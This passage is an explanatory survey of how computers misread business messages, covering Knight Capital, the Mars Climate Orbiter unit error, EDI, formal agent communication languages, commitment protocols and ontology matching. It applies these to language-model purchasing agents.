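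Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff nearly 100 e-mails about the router error, but nobody acted on them, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

In one attempted repair, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This is a common response to a faulty update, but the new code was sound, and the problem was that the eighth server lacked it. With the old code back in use, the flag could start Power Peg on all eight servers.

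A new flag would probably have been safer, because the eighth server would not have recognized it and might have ignored it or rejected the orders. The programmers instead reused an old flag, which the server treated as a valid instruction and carried out.

Knight could have compared the software on its eight servers, but companies that trade with each other usually can't inspect each other's systems, and they update at different times. The EDI reply code AT poses the same risk as Knight's flag because its use changed between two editions of the federal guidelines. Any term that a language-model agent interprets differently after an update also poses this risk.

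### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The orbiter used spinning wheels to keep its orientation and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow the wheels down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's ground software, Small Forces, calculated the impulse of each firing (the force multiplied by the time it acts), and JPL's navigators used the results to work out where the craft was going.

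NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a mismatch in units of impulse. The project's interface specification required newton-seconds, but the Small Forces software produced pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor.

Suppose one firing has an impulse of 1 pound-force second. The file contains the number 1, and the navigators read it as 1 newton-second when the true value is 4.45. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in speed. For a spacecraft of 600 kilograms, about the orbiter's mass at launch, the results are:

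| | Impulse (newton-seconds) | Change in speed (millimeters per second) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4.45 | 7.4 |
| What the navigators calculated | 1 | 1.7 |
| Error | 3.45 | 5.7 |

A velocity error of 5.7 millimeters per second puts the craft about 500 meters from its calculated position after a day and, ignoring gravity, about 50 kilometers after 100 days. The orbiter also fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Its solar panels were all on one side, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly and the thrusters had to slow its reaction wheels more often.

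The error could have been found much earlier. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files because they contained format errors. Instead, they used e-mails from Lockheed Martin to learn when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves. By April 1999, engineers had fixed the format and the files loaded properly, but the data were still in the wrong unit. Within about a week, the navigators saw signs that the files understated the thrusters' effect. They raised their concerns informally, and nobody found the cause.

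On September 23, 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars. The navigators had planned for it to pass about 226 kilometers above the surface. Later calculations put the real altitude at about 57 kilometers, below the 80 kilometers that engineers thought was the minimum it could survive. NASA lost the $125 million spacecraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

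The specification named the right unit but, like a written definition in a JSON schema, it could only help if someone checked the software against it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains that neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. The investigators also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test, which would have followed a known thruster firing from Lockheed Martin's calculation to JPL's predicted path. The navigation software could not determine the unit from the number alone.

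The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the thrusters' performance, and only the ground software had the error, so comparing the two figures could have revealed the factor of 4.45. In SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a NASA official accepted that such mistakes happen and blamed the agency's failure to detect this one. The board's eight contributing causes, which Isbell and Savage summarized for NASA, also included inconsistent communication and training within the project.

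### From misreading to harm

The three failures followed a similar sequence. A computer received input that looked normal, and nobody checked it against an independent source in time. The error grew through repetition until a person or a system took an action that no later message could undo.

| Step | Facebook shares | Knight Capital | Mars Climate Orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible value | No confirmation, as when an order has not traded | A valid flag | A number that could have been in either unit |
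| No independent check | Brokers could not look up their trades until 1:50 p.m. | Nobody compared the eight servers | Nobody ran a complete end-to-end test |
| Repetition or accumulation | The systems sent the same orders again | The router kept trading after it had filled the orders | Each firing added to the error in the path |
| Irreversible action | UBS bought shares at market prices | Knight bought and sold shares at market prices | The orbiter entered the atmosphere |

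The spacecraft was lost, but UBS and Knight could still trade out of their positions at prices other traders would accept. Similarly, a buyer who tries to return unwanted bearings may have to pay for shipping, and the seller may refuse to take them back.

A single misreading can also do harm, as the misreading of "approved" did in the bearings order. Repetition mainly explains how small orders and tiny thruster firings could lead to such large losses.

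### How far the sequence applies to language-model agents

Language-model agents have an advantage when a value looks plausible by itself but odd in context. Power Peg could not detect that thousands of trades were abnormal for a small customer order. An agent that could see both the order size and the number of trades might well stop and ask. For Mars Climate Orbiter, an agent might also calculate the expected impulse from the thruster's specifications and notice that the reported value was too small.

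But JPL's navigators also noticed that something was wrong, and the spacecraft was still lost. An agent needs someone to report its doubts to and the authority to stop while it waits for an answer. It also has to raise those doubts, and the models in Li, Wu and Meng's experiments often didn't ask for clarification.

Agents can make independent checks with little effort, but the wording of the question matters. If the manufacturer's agent asks "Is order 4471 approved?", the distributor's agent can truthfully say yes, because the customer's credit is good. Asking "How many bearings have you reserved for order 4471?" would reveal the mismatch. Asking a second copy of the same model to review the exchange is a weaker check, because the copy may make the same assumption. No question would have helped UBS much while NASDAQ could not say which orders had traded. An agent in that situation would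 have to wait or accept the risk of buying twice.

Speed is a smaller concern than Knight's case might suggest, because today's language models take far longer to make a decision than a trading router, which can send hundreds of orders in a second. But they are faster than purchasing clerks, and a company can run many copies at once. If a manufacturer's agents all read "approved" as a closed deal, they could make the same mistake with fifty suppliers in one morning. Each supplier would see only its own order, so none could spot the pattern.

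A standard defence against duplicate orders is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the buyer attaches to a request. The seller carries out only one request with that identifier, however many copies arrive. This works well when conventional software resends a message after a lost reply. But a language-model agent might instead write a new request with a new identifier, or give up on the first seller and buy from another, and the key would not prevent either duplicate. The software around the agent can reduce this risk by creating the identifier itself and recording each purchase as pending until it knows the outcome.

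Errors by language-model agents may also be harder to correct. Once JPL's engineers knew about the factor of 4.45, they could apply it to every number in the files. But an agent may read "limit" as a monthly total in one exchange and as a cap on each shipment in the next. The company would then have to review its past orders individually, since no single correction would fit them all.

The time available for correction ranged from the 45 minutes that Knight's router ran to the roughly five months NASA had after the files became readable. UBS went more than two hours without confirmations. Agents can shorten this period to seconds if they negotiate, pay and release goods in one exchange. Companies can lengthen it by delaying large payments or by limiting how much an agent may commit before a person reviews the total. That limit has to count orders whose outcome is still unknown. A limit on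 confirmed purchases alone would not have stopped UBS's repeated orders in time, because the confirmations did not arrive until 1:50 p.m.

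## Formal languages for business messages and software agents

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to define the meanings that EDI leaves to private arrangements. They designed formal languages in which the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, so a program that has those meanings and the rules for combining them could interpret a message that no programmer had foreseen. None of these languages replaced EDI, but work on them produced an exact way to describe what a company is obliged to do after its agent replies "approved".

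### McCarthy's common language

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, made one of the first proposals in *The Common Business Communication Language* (1982). He took up a 1965 prediction by the engineer Paul Baran, who imagined an inventory computer displaying a request for pencils to a purchasing clerk. The clerk would type an order, and a second clerk would enter it into the supplier's computer. McCarthy wanted to remove both clerks and let any two organizations communicate without prior arrangement. Two agents that meet for the first time also have no prior arrangement.

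McCarthy's messages were nested lists, such as `(REQUEST-QUOTE (YOUR-STOCK-NUMBER A7305) (UNITS 100))`. The first word of each list determined how to interpret the rest. A phrase could appear anywhere a number could, so a buyer might order "the same stock number as last week". A computer that received a message it could not interpret would pass it to a person.

The syntax was easy, but McCarthy found it unexpectedly hard to decide what the language should be able to express. Delivery terms alone seemed endlessly varied. A buyer might want air freight on any airline but one, unless avoiding that airline would delay delivery by more than a day, or might want the goods shipped by truck with the model number hidden from a competitor.

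A program would also need rules for inferring what a message leaves out. McCarthy (1987) pointed out in a letter that if an order names no means of delivery, any standard method will do, and that such inferences can have legal force. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, the seller may choose air freight until the buyer rules it out.

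The project made little progress. In *Proposal for starting work on CBCL*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that he had expected "a grubby standardization project" but instead had to formalize part of the semantics of ordinary language. The proposal sought up to $40,000 to employ Anne Gardner, a lawyer with a new doctorate in computer science and the first person who had wanted to work on the project. By 1987 the research institute SRI International had also taken up the idea and dropped it for lack of a sponsor.

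### The case against EDI

In the 1990s, a small group of researchers argued that EDI's design was at fault. Each X12 document number covers both what the sender is doing and what the document is about. A company can easily find every request for a quotation in its records by searching for document 840. But Kimbrough and Moore (1997) pointed out in *On Automated Message Processing in Electronic Commerce and Work Support Systems* that the company can't easily find everything it requested from one supplier, because scores of document types are requests and their numbers don't mark them as such. X12 also had more than 600 codes for kinds of dates, including separate ones for a promised, requested or scheduled delivery. SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, had the opposite problem, because a fund manager could use the same message type to report a new currency deal or to cancel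 an earlier message.

Scott Moore also found that he could not use EDI to tell a customer that a shipment had not gone out after an earlier message said it had, Covington reports in *On Designing a Language for Electronic Commerce*. Suppose the bearings distributor sends a ship notice on Monday and the truck then breaks down in the yard. The distributor can telephone, but it has no EDI document that corrects the notice, so the manufacturer's computer goes on counting 500 bearings as in transit.

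Kimbrough and Moore developed a Formal Language for Business Communication (FLBC), and Covington sketched a Language for Electronic Commerce (LEC). Both were meant to build messages from reusable elements, much as a programming language does. In LEC, for example, a quantity would consist of a number and a unit, and each unit would belong to a dimension such as weight or currency. A program could then convert meters to fathoms and would reject a conversion from meters to ounces. The same design might have helped NASA with Mars Climate Orbiter if Lockheed Martin's software had labelled its figures with the correct unit.

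### Requests, promises and acceptances

The researchers based their languages on speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the mid-20th century. The theory starts from the idea that people do things by speaking, such as requesting, promising and accepting. It divides an utterance, written F(P), into a proposition, P, and an illocutionary force, F, which is what the speaker does with the proposition. *Speech Acts, Electronic Commerce, and KQML* (Covington, 1997) gives an example of four different forces applied to nearly the same proposition. A speaker can state that the cat is on the mat, ask whether it is, order someone to put it there or promise that it will be there.

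In the bearings order, the two readings of "approved" differ in both respects:

- Distributor: assert(the customer's credit is good)
- Manufacturer: promise(500 bearings will arrive by November 16)

Forces can also apply to other forces. Kimbrough and Moore analyze a request for a quotation as request(promise(P)), because the buyer asks the seller to promise delivery at a price. The seller's promise depends on a promise of payment, which the buyer makes by accepting. Their language can combine four basic forces (assert, direct, commit and declare) to express messages that each need a separate document number in X12. A company could find all its requests by searching for messages of the form request(X).

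In his 1987 letter, McCarthy called the approach overkill for one aspect of the problem and predicted that the philosophers' categories would be too few once someone designed a real language.

### One purchase message in three notations

Covington used the same example as Kimbrough and Moore, in which Y Co. asks X, Inc. for a quotation on 30,000 circuit networks in two deliveries. The table compares the main parts of the message in X12, LEC and FLBC-2, the version of FLBC in the 1997 article.

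| | X12 | LEC | FLBC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of message | `ST*840*159` | `we request: you inform us: price of:` | `request`, with a `quote` inside it |
| Item | `PO1*1*30000*EA*0.42*PN*747355` | `part_no:747355` | `itemID('d1', 747355)` |
| First delivery | `SCH*10000*EA****002*820604` | `qty=20000, date≤82/06/04` | `numberOfUnits('d1', 747355, 10000)` and `after('d1', 820604)` |
| Second delivery | `SCH*20000*EA****002*820709` | `qty=20000, date≤82/07/09` | `numberOfUnits('d1', 747355, 20000)` and `after('d2', 820709)` |

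The two formal versions give the dates opposite meanings. In LEC, the first delivery must arrive by June 4, 1982. In FLBC-2, it must arrive after June 4, a reading that follows an English translation by the X12 committee. Code 002 in the original record means only "Delivery Requested". X12 has other codes for delivery on or after a date (071) and on or before it (074), but the sample uses neither. A supplier following the FLBC-2 version could deliver on June 20 and be on time, while a buyer who meant the LEC version would consider the goods sixteen days late.

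Both formal versions also contain errors. The LEC version asks for 20,000 units in the first delivery instead of 10,000. The FLBC-2 version assigns both quantities to the first delivery, `d1`, and none to the second. Neither version repeats the total of 30,000 given in the X12 record, which would have exposed the LEC error.

These examples were illustrations in research papers and weren't used in real trade, but they show where a formal language helps. Someone who writes a date in LEC has to choose between "by" and "after", so anyone who reads the message can see the choice. The writer may still choose something other than what the buyer meant. Kimbrough and Moore noted that the price in the record was also open to interpretation. Y Co. presumably wanted X, Inc. to confirm 42 cents per unit, but Kimbrough and Moore added that trading partners did apply different rules to this document.

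### Missing background and useful ambiguity

Conventional EDI software copies data into the right fields. A program that receives LEC would have to draw inferences, and Covington warned that this creates a new way to fail. The receiver may be unable to act on a well-formed, reasonable request because it lacks background knowledge that the sender assumed. If the manufacturer orders "the same bearings as last quarter", a distributor that has just replaced its order database may have no record of last quarter's order.

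Covington replied that nobody could have sent such a message in EDI, so companies would be no worse off. That is true if the distributor's program notices that information is missing and asks for it. If the program picks the wrong order from last quarter and ships those bearings, the manufacturer is worse off than if it had had to type a part number. Covington did want programs to request clarification and to be cautious about actions that might prove mistaken.

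Covington also observed that business sometimes relies on ambiguity. The parties to a contract may in good faith leave a point open because they can't foresee the details. For example, the manufacturer and distributor might agree to share the cost of "unusual" delays and settle what counts as unusual if a delay occurs. A language that required a definition up front could hold up a deal that both companies want.

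### KQML and FIPA ACL

Another group of researchers designed languages for software agents in general. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research program funded by ARPA, the US defense research agency, in the early 1990s. A KQML message is a wrapper around content in some other language. Its first word, called a performative, identifies the speech act. The manufacturer's agent could ask for a price like this:

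```
(ask-one
  :sender    pump-buyer
  :receiver  bearing-seller
  :language  Prolog
  :ontology  bearing-catalogue
  :content   "price(6204, Price)")
```

The performative `ask-one` requests a single answer. The `:language` field identifies the language of the content, here the programming language Prolog. The `:ontology` field names an ontology, a machine-readable list of a domain's concepts and the relations between them, where the receiver can look up what `price` and `6204` refer to. The field lets an agent refuse a message that uses an ontology it doesn't have. It does not help if both agents have a file called `bearing-catalogue` but only one of the files includes shipping in `price`.

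In the 1993 version of KQML, an agent could use `deny` to retract any earlier message, which Moore had found impossible in EDI. The 1997 revision changed `deny` to mean that a statement is false, and Covington complained that the language no longer had a general way to cancel a speech act. If an agent built for the 1993 version sent `deny` to withdraw a message, an agent built for the 1997 version would treat it as a claim that a statement was false. Even within one version, the reply `sorry` could mean either that there were no more answers or that the agent could not process the question.

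KQML had no performative for promises, which was a more serious gap for commerce. Covington credits this criticism to the researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who argued that a statement about the future is no substitute for a promise. If the distributor's agent tells the manufacturer that the bearings will leave on Friday, it may only be forecasting, and a forecast can turn out wrong without anyone having broken a promise.

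The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a successor called the FIPA Agent Communication Language, or FIPA ACL. Its library of speech acts, which FIPA (2002) published as a standard, includes acts for proposing, agreeing and refusing. FIPA defined each act by the mental states of the agents involved. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that a statement φ is true, the definition is:

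```
Precondition:     B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
Intended effect:  B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* believes either that φ is true or that it is false. Uif_j φ means that *j* is unsure about φ but leans toward true or false. The sender must believe the statement and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender aims for the receiver to believe the statement too, but the receiver is free not to.

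Under FIPA's definition, the distributor's agent can inform the manufacturer's agent that 500 bearings are in stock only if it believes this and does not think that the manufacturer's agent already has an opinion about the stock.

### Singh's objection

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to such definitions in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. According to O'Connor's summary in *CBCL* (2026), Singh objected that they rely on mental states that nobody can verify instead of social commitments that others can observe.

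In the stock example, the distributor's agent tells the manufacturer that 500 bearings are available, and the manufacturer later learns that the warehouse was empty. To find out whether the agent followed the FIPA standard, the manufacturer would have to establish what the agent believed when it sent the message. The distributor is unlikely to open its software for inspection. Even if it did, the agent might be a simple program with nothing that corresponds to a belief. Because outsiders can't test whether an agent followed the standard, a cheated customer can't use it as grounds for a complaint.

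FIPA's definitions are still useful inside one company because they specify when an agent should send a message, and an engineer who controls the agent can check whether it follows the rule. If the agent uses a language model, even the company that runs it may struggle to check this. The model might state that the bearings are in stock when the database it consulted shows none, and it isn't obvious whether its "belief" lies in the database, its written reasoning or the network's internal activity.

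### Commitments and the word "approved"

Singh's alternative was to define a message by the public obligations it creates. Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. Suppose the two companies have agreed that "approved" closes a deal, with payment in advance. At $14.50 each, 500 bearings cost $7,250, so the distributor's reply to order 4471 creates this commitment:

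C(distributor, manufacturer, $7,250 paid by November 9, 500 bearings delivered by November 16)

What happens next changes the state of the commitment:

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| November 2: the distributor replies "approved" | Creation. The distributor will owe the bearings if the manufacturer pays in time |
| November 6: the manufacturer pays $7,250 | The condition is met, so the distributor now owes the bearings outright |
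| November 13: 500 bearings arrive | Discharge. The distributor owes nothing more |
| Or, November 4: the distributor withdraws before payment | Cancellation, if the companies' rules allow it |
| Or, November 16 ends with only 200 bearings delivered | Violation. The distributor has broken its commitment |

The companies need a rule for cancellation because a promise is worth little if the debtor can withdraw it at will. They might allow the distributor to cancel until the manufacturer pays, or require it to compensate the manufacturer afterward. The manufacturer, as the creditor, could also release the distributor from its obligation.

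An outsider can check every step from the messages, the bank transfer and the delivery receipt, without knowing what either agent believed. If only 200 bearings arrive on time, the distributor has violated the commitment, even if it always intended to fulfill it.

Under the distributor's definition of "approved", the reply creates no commitment to deliver, so the same delivery record on November 16 shows no violation. Commitments make the difference easy to state, although they don't determine which definition applies. Before it pays, a cautious purchasing agent could ask, "Does your reply oblige you to deliver 500 bearings by November 16?" If the answer is no, the agent can keep its inquiry with the other supplier open.

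The notation also requires the name of a debtor. To write the return clause as a commitment, the manufacturer would have to replace "vendor" with a company's name, which would show the distributor's agent that the distributor is the debtor. Other words would still be ambiguous, such as "delivered", which could mean that the bearings have left the distributor's warehouse or that they have reached the manufacturer's.

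### Protocols built on information

Commitments define what a message means, but agents also need rules for when they may send it. In 2011 Singh introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). Instead of prescribing an order of messages, BSPL specifies what information a sender needs before it can send each one, as Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) explain in *Kiko*. A simple purchase could look like this:

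```
Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out decision

  Buyer -> Seller: request[out ID, out item]
  Seller -> Buyer: quote[in ID, in item, out price]
  Buyer -> Seller: accept[in ID, in item, in price, out decision]
  Buyer -> Seller: reject[in ID, in item, in price, out decision]
}
```

The sender of a message must already have any value marked `in`, and it creates any value marked `out`. The buyer can't accept before it receives a price, because `accept` needs one. It also can't both accept and reject, since each message would create the value `decision` and a purchase can have only one. These rules hold even if the network delivers messages late or out of order. They don't specify what "accept" obliges the buyer to do, so the companies would still have to attach a commitment to it.

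BSPL's developers came to consider it too low-level for most programmers. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) compares it to an assembly language, the notation closest to a computer's own instructions. Programmers can instead use a newer language, Langshaw, to specify actions and which party has the authority to set each value. Software then generates the BSPL protocol from this specification.

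In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) used Langshaw to model the checkout process in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard for purchases by AI agents. They found that UCP depends on an unwritten assumption that a buyer's agent waits for a reply before sending its next message. If the agent reduces an order from 500 bearings to 300 and immediately completes the purchase, the second message can arrive first, and the seller then processes an order for 500. They also found that Google's sample code gives each request a new random idempotency key, so the key can't prevent a duplicate when the agent's own software retries a request.

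In the main Langshaw version, nobody can alter an order once it exists. To change one, the buyer's agent cancels it and creates another, so it is always clear which version the buyer is completing. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer therefore can't tell whether a customer who cancels has left or is only revising the order. A seller that returns reserved bearings to general stock after every cancellation could sell them to someone else before the new order arrives.

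A Langshaw agent completed purchases with Google's sample server, which suggests that companies could adopt such protocols one at a time. The buyer's agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client, although connecting it to Google's server took another 163. The test used conventionally programmed agents, but in principle a language model could choose among the actions the protocol permits at each step, and the surrounding software would block any others.

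O'Connor has also revived McCarthy's idea, including the name CBCL. Agents start with eight performatives and can send each other definitions of new ones, grouped into "dialects". O'Connor proved 176 theorems in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, including one showing that new dialects never make messages ambiguous to parse. The proofs concern form, and O'Connor states that they don't establish agreement on meaning. A dialect can include worked examples, which the receiver runs to see whether it gets the same output. This would reveal a misconfigured template, but two agents could produce identical output for "approved" and still do different things with it. To address this, O'Connor follows Singh in treating adoption of a dialect as a public commitment to its stated meaning, so an agent that departs from that meaning is in breach.

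### Why few companies adopted them

These languages could do things that EDI could not. They distinguished a promise from a report, let an agent retract a message and defined obligations so that an outsider could check them. But switching to them would have been difficult for companies that already had a working system. According to Kimbrough and Moore, about 70,000 businesses were using EDI in the mid-1990s. The first company to switch would have needed translation to communicate with any of its partners, and Covington expected translation from LEC into X12 to be much harder than the reverse, because much of what LEC can express has no equivalent in X12. In practice, the company could have told its partners only what it could already say in EDI.

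EDI's crude numbering also lets a computer determine from the document number, without inference, whether it can process a message. Covington wanted to keep this advantage. Large buyers such as Walmart, which had their own guides, had little need for a language that worked between strangers.

When companies moved on from older EDI formats, many chose XML, a general-purpose way of labelling data. In *EDI, XML, and the Transparency Problem in Electronic Commerce*, Kimbrough (2005) argued that XML was a good way to carry messages but did not provide a theory of what they mean. Kimbrough accepted that the transparency problem would never disappear entirely and that companies could do business anyway.

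Some researchers favored KQML and FIPA ACL, but developers of language-model agents did not build on them. *Coral Protocol* (2025), a white paper for a newer system, attributes this to the languages' reliance on a shared ontology and on trust in other agents' reported beliefs, both hard to guarantee among strangers. It adds that developers often prefer lightweight data formats or ordinary language. O'Connor cites surveys which found that communities had extended the languages into incompatible dialects that were hard to reuse without the original developers.

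Language models have since removed one of the main reasons for a formal language. Kimbrough and Moore chose theirs in 1997 because computers could not reliably understand English. Today one agent can send another the message "Find out how much item 66A costs!" (an example from *Contemporary Agent Technology*, 2025), and the receiver will recognize it as a request without a performative to label it. The agents can also discuss what a word means during the exchange. But their messages no longer leave a record that a simple program can check.

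Two agents could combine the approaches by negotiating in English and then writing the result as a formal commitment that both must confirm before any payment. A language model can draft the commitment in seconds, so the effort is worthwhile even for a single order. The weak point is the translation into formal terms, as the circuit networks showed. Each agent could test the translation with a concrete case, such as "If the goods arrive on June 20, are they late?"

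## Matching two vocabularies by machine: what "vendor" means

KQML and FIPA ACL let a sender name the ontology that defines its terms, but when each company has its own ontology, this doesn't tell the receiver how those terms relate to its own. Researchers have therefore built software to work out these relations. Its basic output is a correspondence, a statement that a concept in one ontology equals, includes or overlaps a concept in the other. A set of correspondences between two ontologies is called an alignment.

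### Two definitions of a vendor

Suppose the pump manufacturer starts buying spare parts through an online marketplace. In the manufacturer's purchasing system, a vendor is a legal entity that has passed two checks: it is not on sanctions lists, which identify people and companies that others may not do business with, and its bank account belongs to it. In the marketplace's system, a vendor is any account that lists goods for sale. The two companies differ on what a seller must do to qualify as a vendor, whereas in the bearings order the disagreement was about which firm the word referred to.

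The manufacturer's purchasing agent follows the rule "pay only vendors". To apply it on the marketplace, the agent needs a correspondence between the two concepts. A program that compares names finds the same word on both sides and concludes:

```
market:Vendor ≡ buyer:Vendor
```

The prefix shows whose term it is, and ≡ means that the two concepts have exactly the same members. Suppose 1,000 accounts list goods, and companies that have passed the manufacturer's checks run 600 of them. The rule now lets the agent pay the other 400 too, although nobody has changed it, and the payment log will list every payee as a vendor.

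A correct correspondence has to include the missing conditions:

```
market:Vendor ⊓ LegalEntity ⊓ ∃passed.SanctionsCheck ⊓ ∃passed.BankCheck  ⊑  buyer:Vendor
```

The symbol ⊓ means "and", ∃passed.SanctionsCheck means "has passed a sanctions check", and ⊑ means that everything on the left also belongs on the right. A marketplace vendor counts as one of the manufacturer's vendors if it is a legal entity and has passed both checks. The two sides are not equal, because the manufacturer also buys from companies that don't use the marketplace. The agent can use this rule to tell which accounts it may pay, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the two concepts overlap.

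The formula treats an account and the company behind it as the same thing. But a company may run several accounts, and an account may pass to another company after the check. The agent needs to know which company it is dealing with, and this can be difficult to establish. Madnick and Zhu point out that "MIT" and "Mass Inst of Tech" can be the same organization in two databases, and that mergers, spin-offs and franchises keep changing how companies are related. If the manufacturer has checked a parent company, it still has to decide whether the check covers a subsidiary that runs the account.

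### Context Interchange

One remedy is for each organization to declare its assumptions in a form that software can read. Researchers at MIT developed this idea in a project called Context Interchange (COIN). It was meant for cases like DaimlerChrysler's four price-earnings ratios, where the sources assumed different earnings periods. In COIN, each source and each receiver of data declares its own assumptions, called its context, and a program called a mediator converts between contexts.

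Gannon, Madnick and colleagues (2009), in *Framework for the Analysis of the Adaptability, Extensibility, and Scalability*, illustrated the problem with three invented intelligence reports:

| Agency | Weight | Height | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 12.14 | 5.67 | 12/11/2004 | Plane arrives in London |
| American | 170 | 68 | 11/15/2004 | Meeting in London |
| German | 77 | 173 | 12/11/2004 | Plane departs from Vienna |

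The three reports seem to describe different people because the British agency records stones and feet, the American agency pounds and inches, and the German agency kilograms and centimeters. After conversion, all three describe someone who weighs about 77 kilograms and is 173 centimeters tall. This person flew from Vienna to London on November 12 and attended a meeting there three days later.

COIN would find this match as follows:

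1. The agencies agree on a short list of concepts, such as that a person has a weight. The list does not fix a unit.
2. Each concept has modifiers, which are settings for whatever may vary, such as the unit of weight. Each agency declares its own value for every modifier.
3. A programmer writes conversions for each modifier, for example a routine that converts between any two units of weight.
4. When an analyst requests the reports, the mediator compares the analyst's context with each agency's and inserts the conversions that the request needs.

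If the analyst works in kilograms, the mediator multiplies the British weight by the number of kilograms in a stone and leaves the German weight unchanged.

The main advantage appears when many organizations exchange data. Gannon and colleagues imagined 150 agencies, each with its own combination of conventions for height, weight, airport codes, country codes, map coordinates and dates. Without a mediator, each agency's data needs a separate conversion program for each of the other 149 agencies, which makes 150 × 149 = 22,350 programs. Organizations end up with such a system without planning it because each new program seems like a small addition. With a common exchange format, as in EDI, each agency needs one program to convert its data into the format and another to convert data out of it, or 300 programs in all.

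In COIN, the number of conversions depends on how many conventions exist, however many agencies use them. If a type of data has *n* conventions and each needs a conversion into every other, that makes *n*(*n* − 1) conversions:

| Type of data | Conventions | Conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 | 12 |
| Weight | 3 | 6 |
| Airport codes | 2 | 2 |
| Country codes | 4 | 12 |
| Map coordinates | 4 | 12 |
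| Dates | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | 56 |

Six general routines, one for each type of data, can replace even these 56. If a 151st agency joined and used existing conventions, the pairwise method would require 300 more programs, while COIN would require only the new agency's declaration.

Country codes show how much can depend on that declaration. "BG" means Bulgaria in one international standard and Bangladesh in an American one, so a report of an explosion in "the capital of BG" could refer to Sofia or Dhaka. Contexts also change over time. Madnick and Zhu describe a table of IBM's share prices in Frankfurt that showed a sudden fall, while the price in New York was steady, because the table had switched from German marks to euros. A later version of COIN lets a source declare when such a change took effect.

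The comparison somewhat favors COIN. One pairwise program may convert dozens of types of data, while a COIN conversion handles only one. The count also excludes the work of discovering what each source means by its data, which Gannon and colleagues left for future research. Someone still has to write 150 declarations, and a wrong declaration would produce wrong conversions without warning.

The mediator also needs a known relationship between the two meanings. It can't convert a price-earnings ratio based on one quarter into one based on a full year without the earnings for the other three quarters. "Vendor" is harder to convert, because no formula can turn an unchecked seller into a checked one. If the manufacturer declared that its vendors have passed two checks and the marketplace declared that its vendors have passed none, the mediator could only detect the difference. The declarations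 would still be useful, because they would show that the agent must not pay until someone has done the checks.

### How ontology matching works

COIN relies on people to connect each organization's data to the shared concepts. Ontology matching is an attempt to automate this work. A matcher is a program that takes two ontologies and returns an alignment, often with a confidence score for each correspondence. Many matchers use some combination of four steps.

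A matcher usually begins by looking for names that are identical, similarly spelled or synonymous, so it might pair "Vendor" with "Vendor" or "Supplier". It can then compare structure, meaning each concept's properties and place in the hierarchy. Both kinds of vendor have an address, a bank account and products, which suggests a match. But the manufacturer's concept falls under "Legal entity" and the marketplace's under "User account", which counts against the match.

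If the ontologies come with data, the matcher can also compare instances, the individual members of each concept. If only 600 of the marketplace's 1,000 vendors appear in the manufacturer's records, that is good evidence that the two concepts are not equal. But companies may not want to share these lists, and a missing seller could be one the manufacturer has never dealt with.

The last step is logical repair, in which the matcher looks for contradictions and removes the correspondences that cause them. Suppose the manufacturer's ontology states that no vendor is a private individual, but some of the marketplace's vendors are. Treating the two concepts as equal would imply that these people both are and are not private individuals, so the matcher would drop the correspondence. If nobody wrote the rule down, the wrong correspondence causes no contradiction and stays in the alignment.

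### Precision, recall and F-measure

To evaluate a matcher, researchers compare its output with a reference alignment, usually prepared by experts. Precision is the share of the matcher's correspondences that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct correspondences that the matcher found. The F-measure, or F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose the reference contains 10 correspondences and a matcher returns 8, of which 6 are correct:

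```
Precision  =  6 / 8   =  0.75
Recall     =  6 / 10  =  0.60
F-measure  =  2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60)  =  0.67
```

### Benchmark results

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run public comparisons of matchers since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 sets of tests, called tracks, and 20 matchers. Some of the matchers used language models. One newcomer, Agent-OM, has a version for commercial models and a cheaper version for open-source ones (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*). Another, LogMapLLM, adds a language model to an older matcher, LogMap.

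In the anatomy track, matchers compare an ontology of the human body with one of the mouse. In the conference track, they compare seven ontologies about organizing academic conferences. The table gives results for some of the matchers and for a baseline that accepts only identical names.

| Matcher | Anatomy: precision | Recall | F-measure | Conference: precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
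| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
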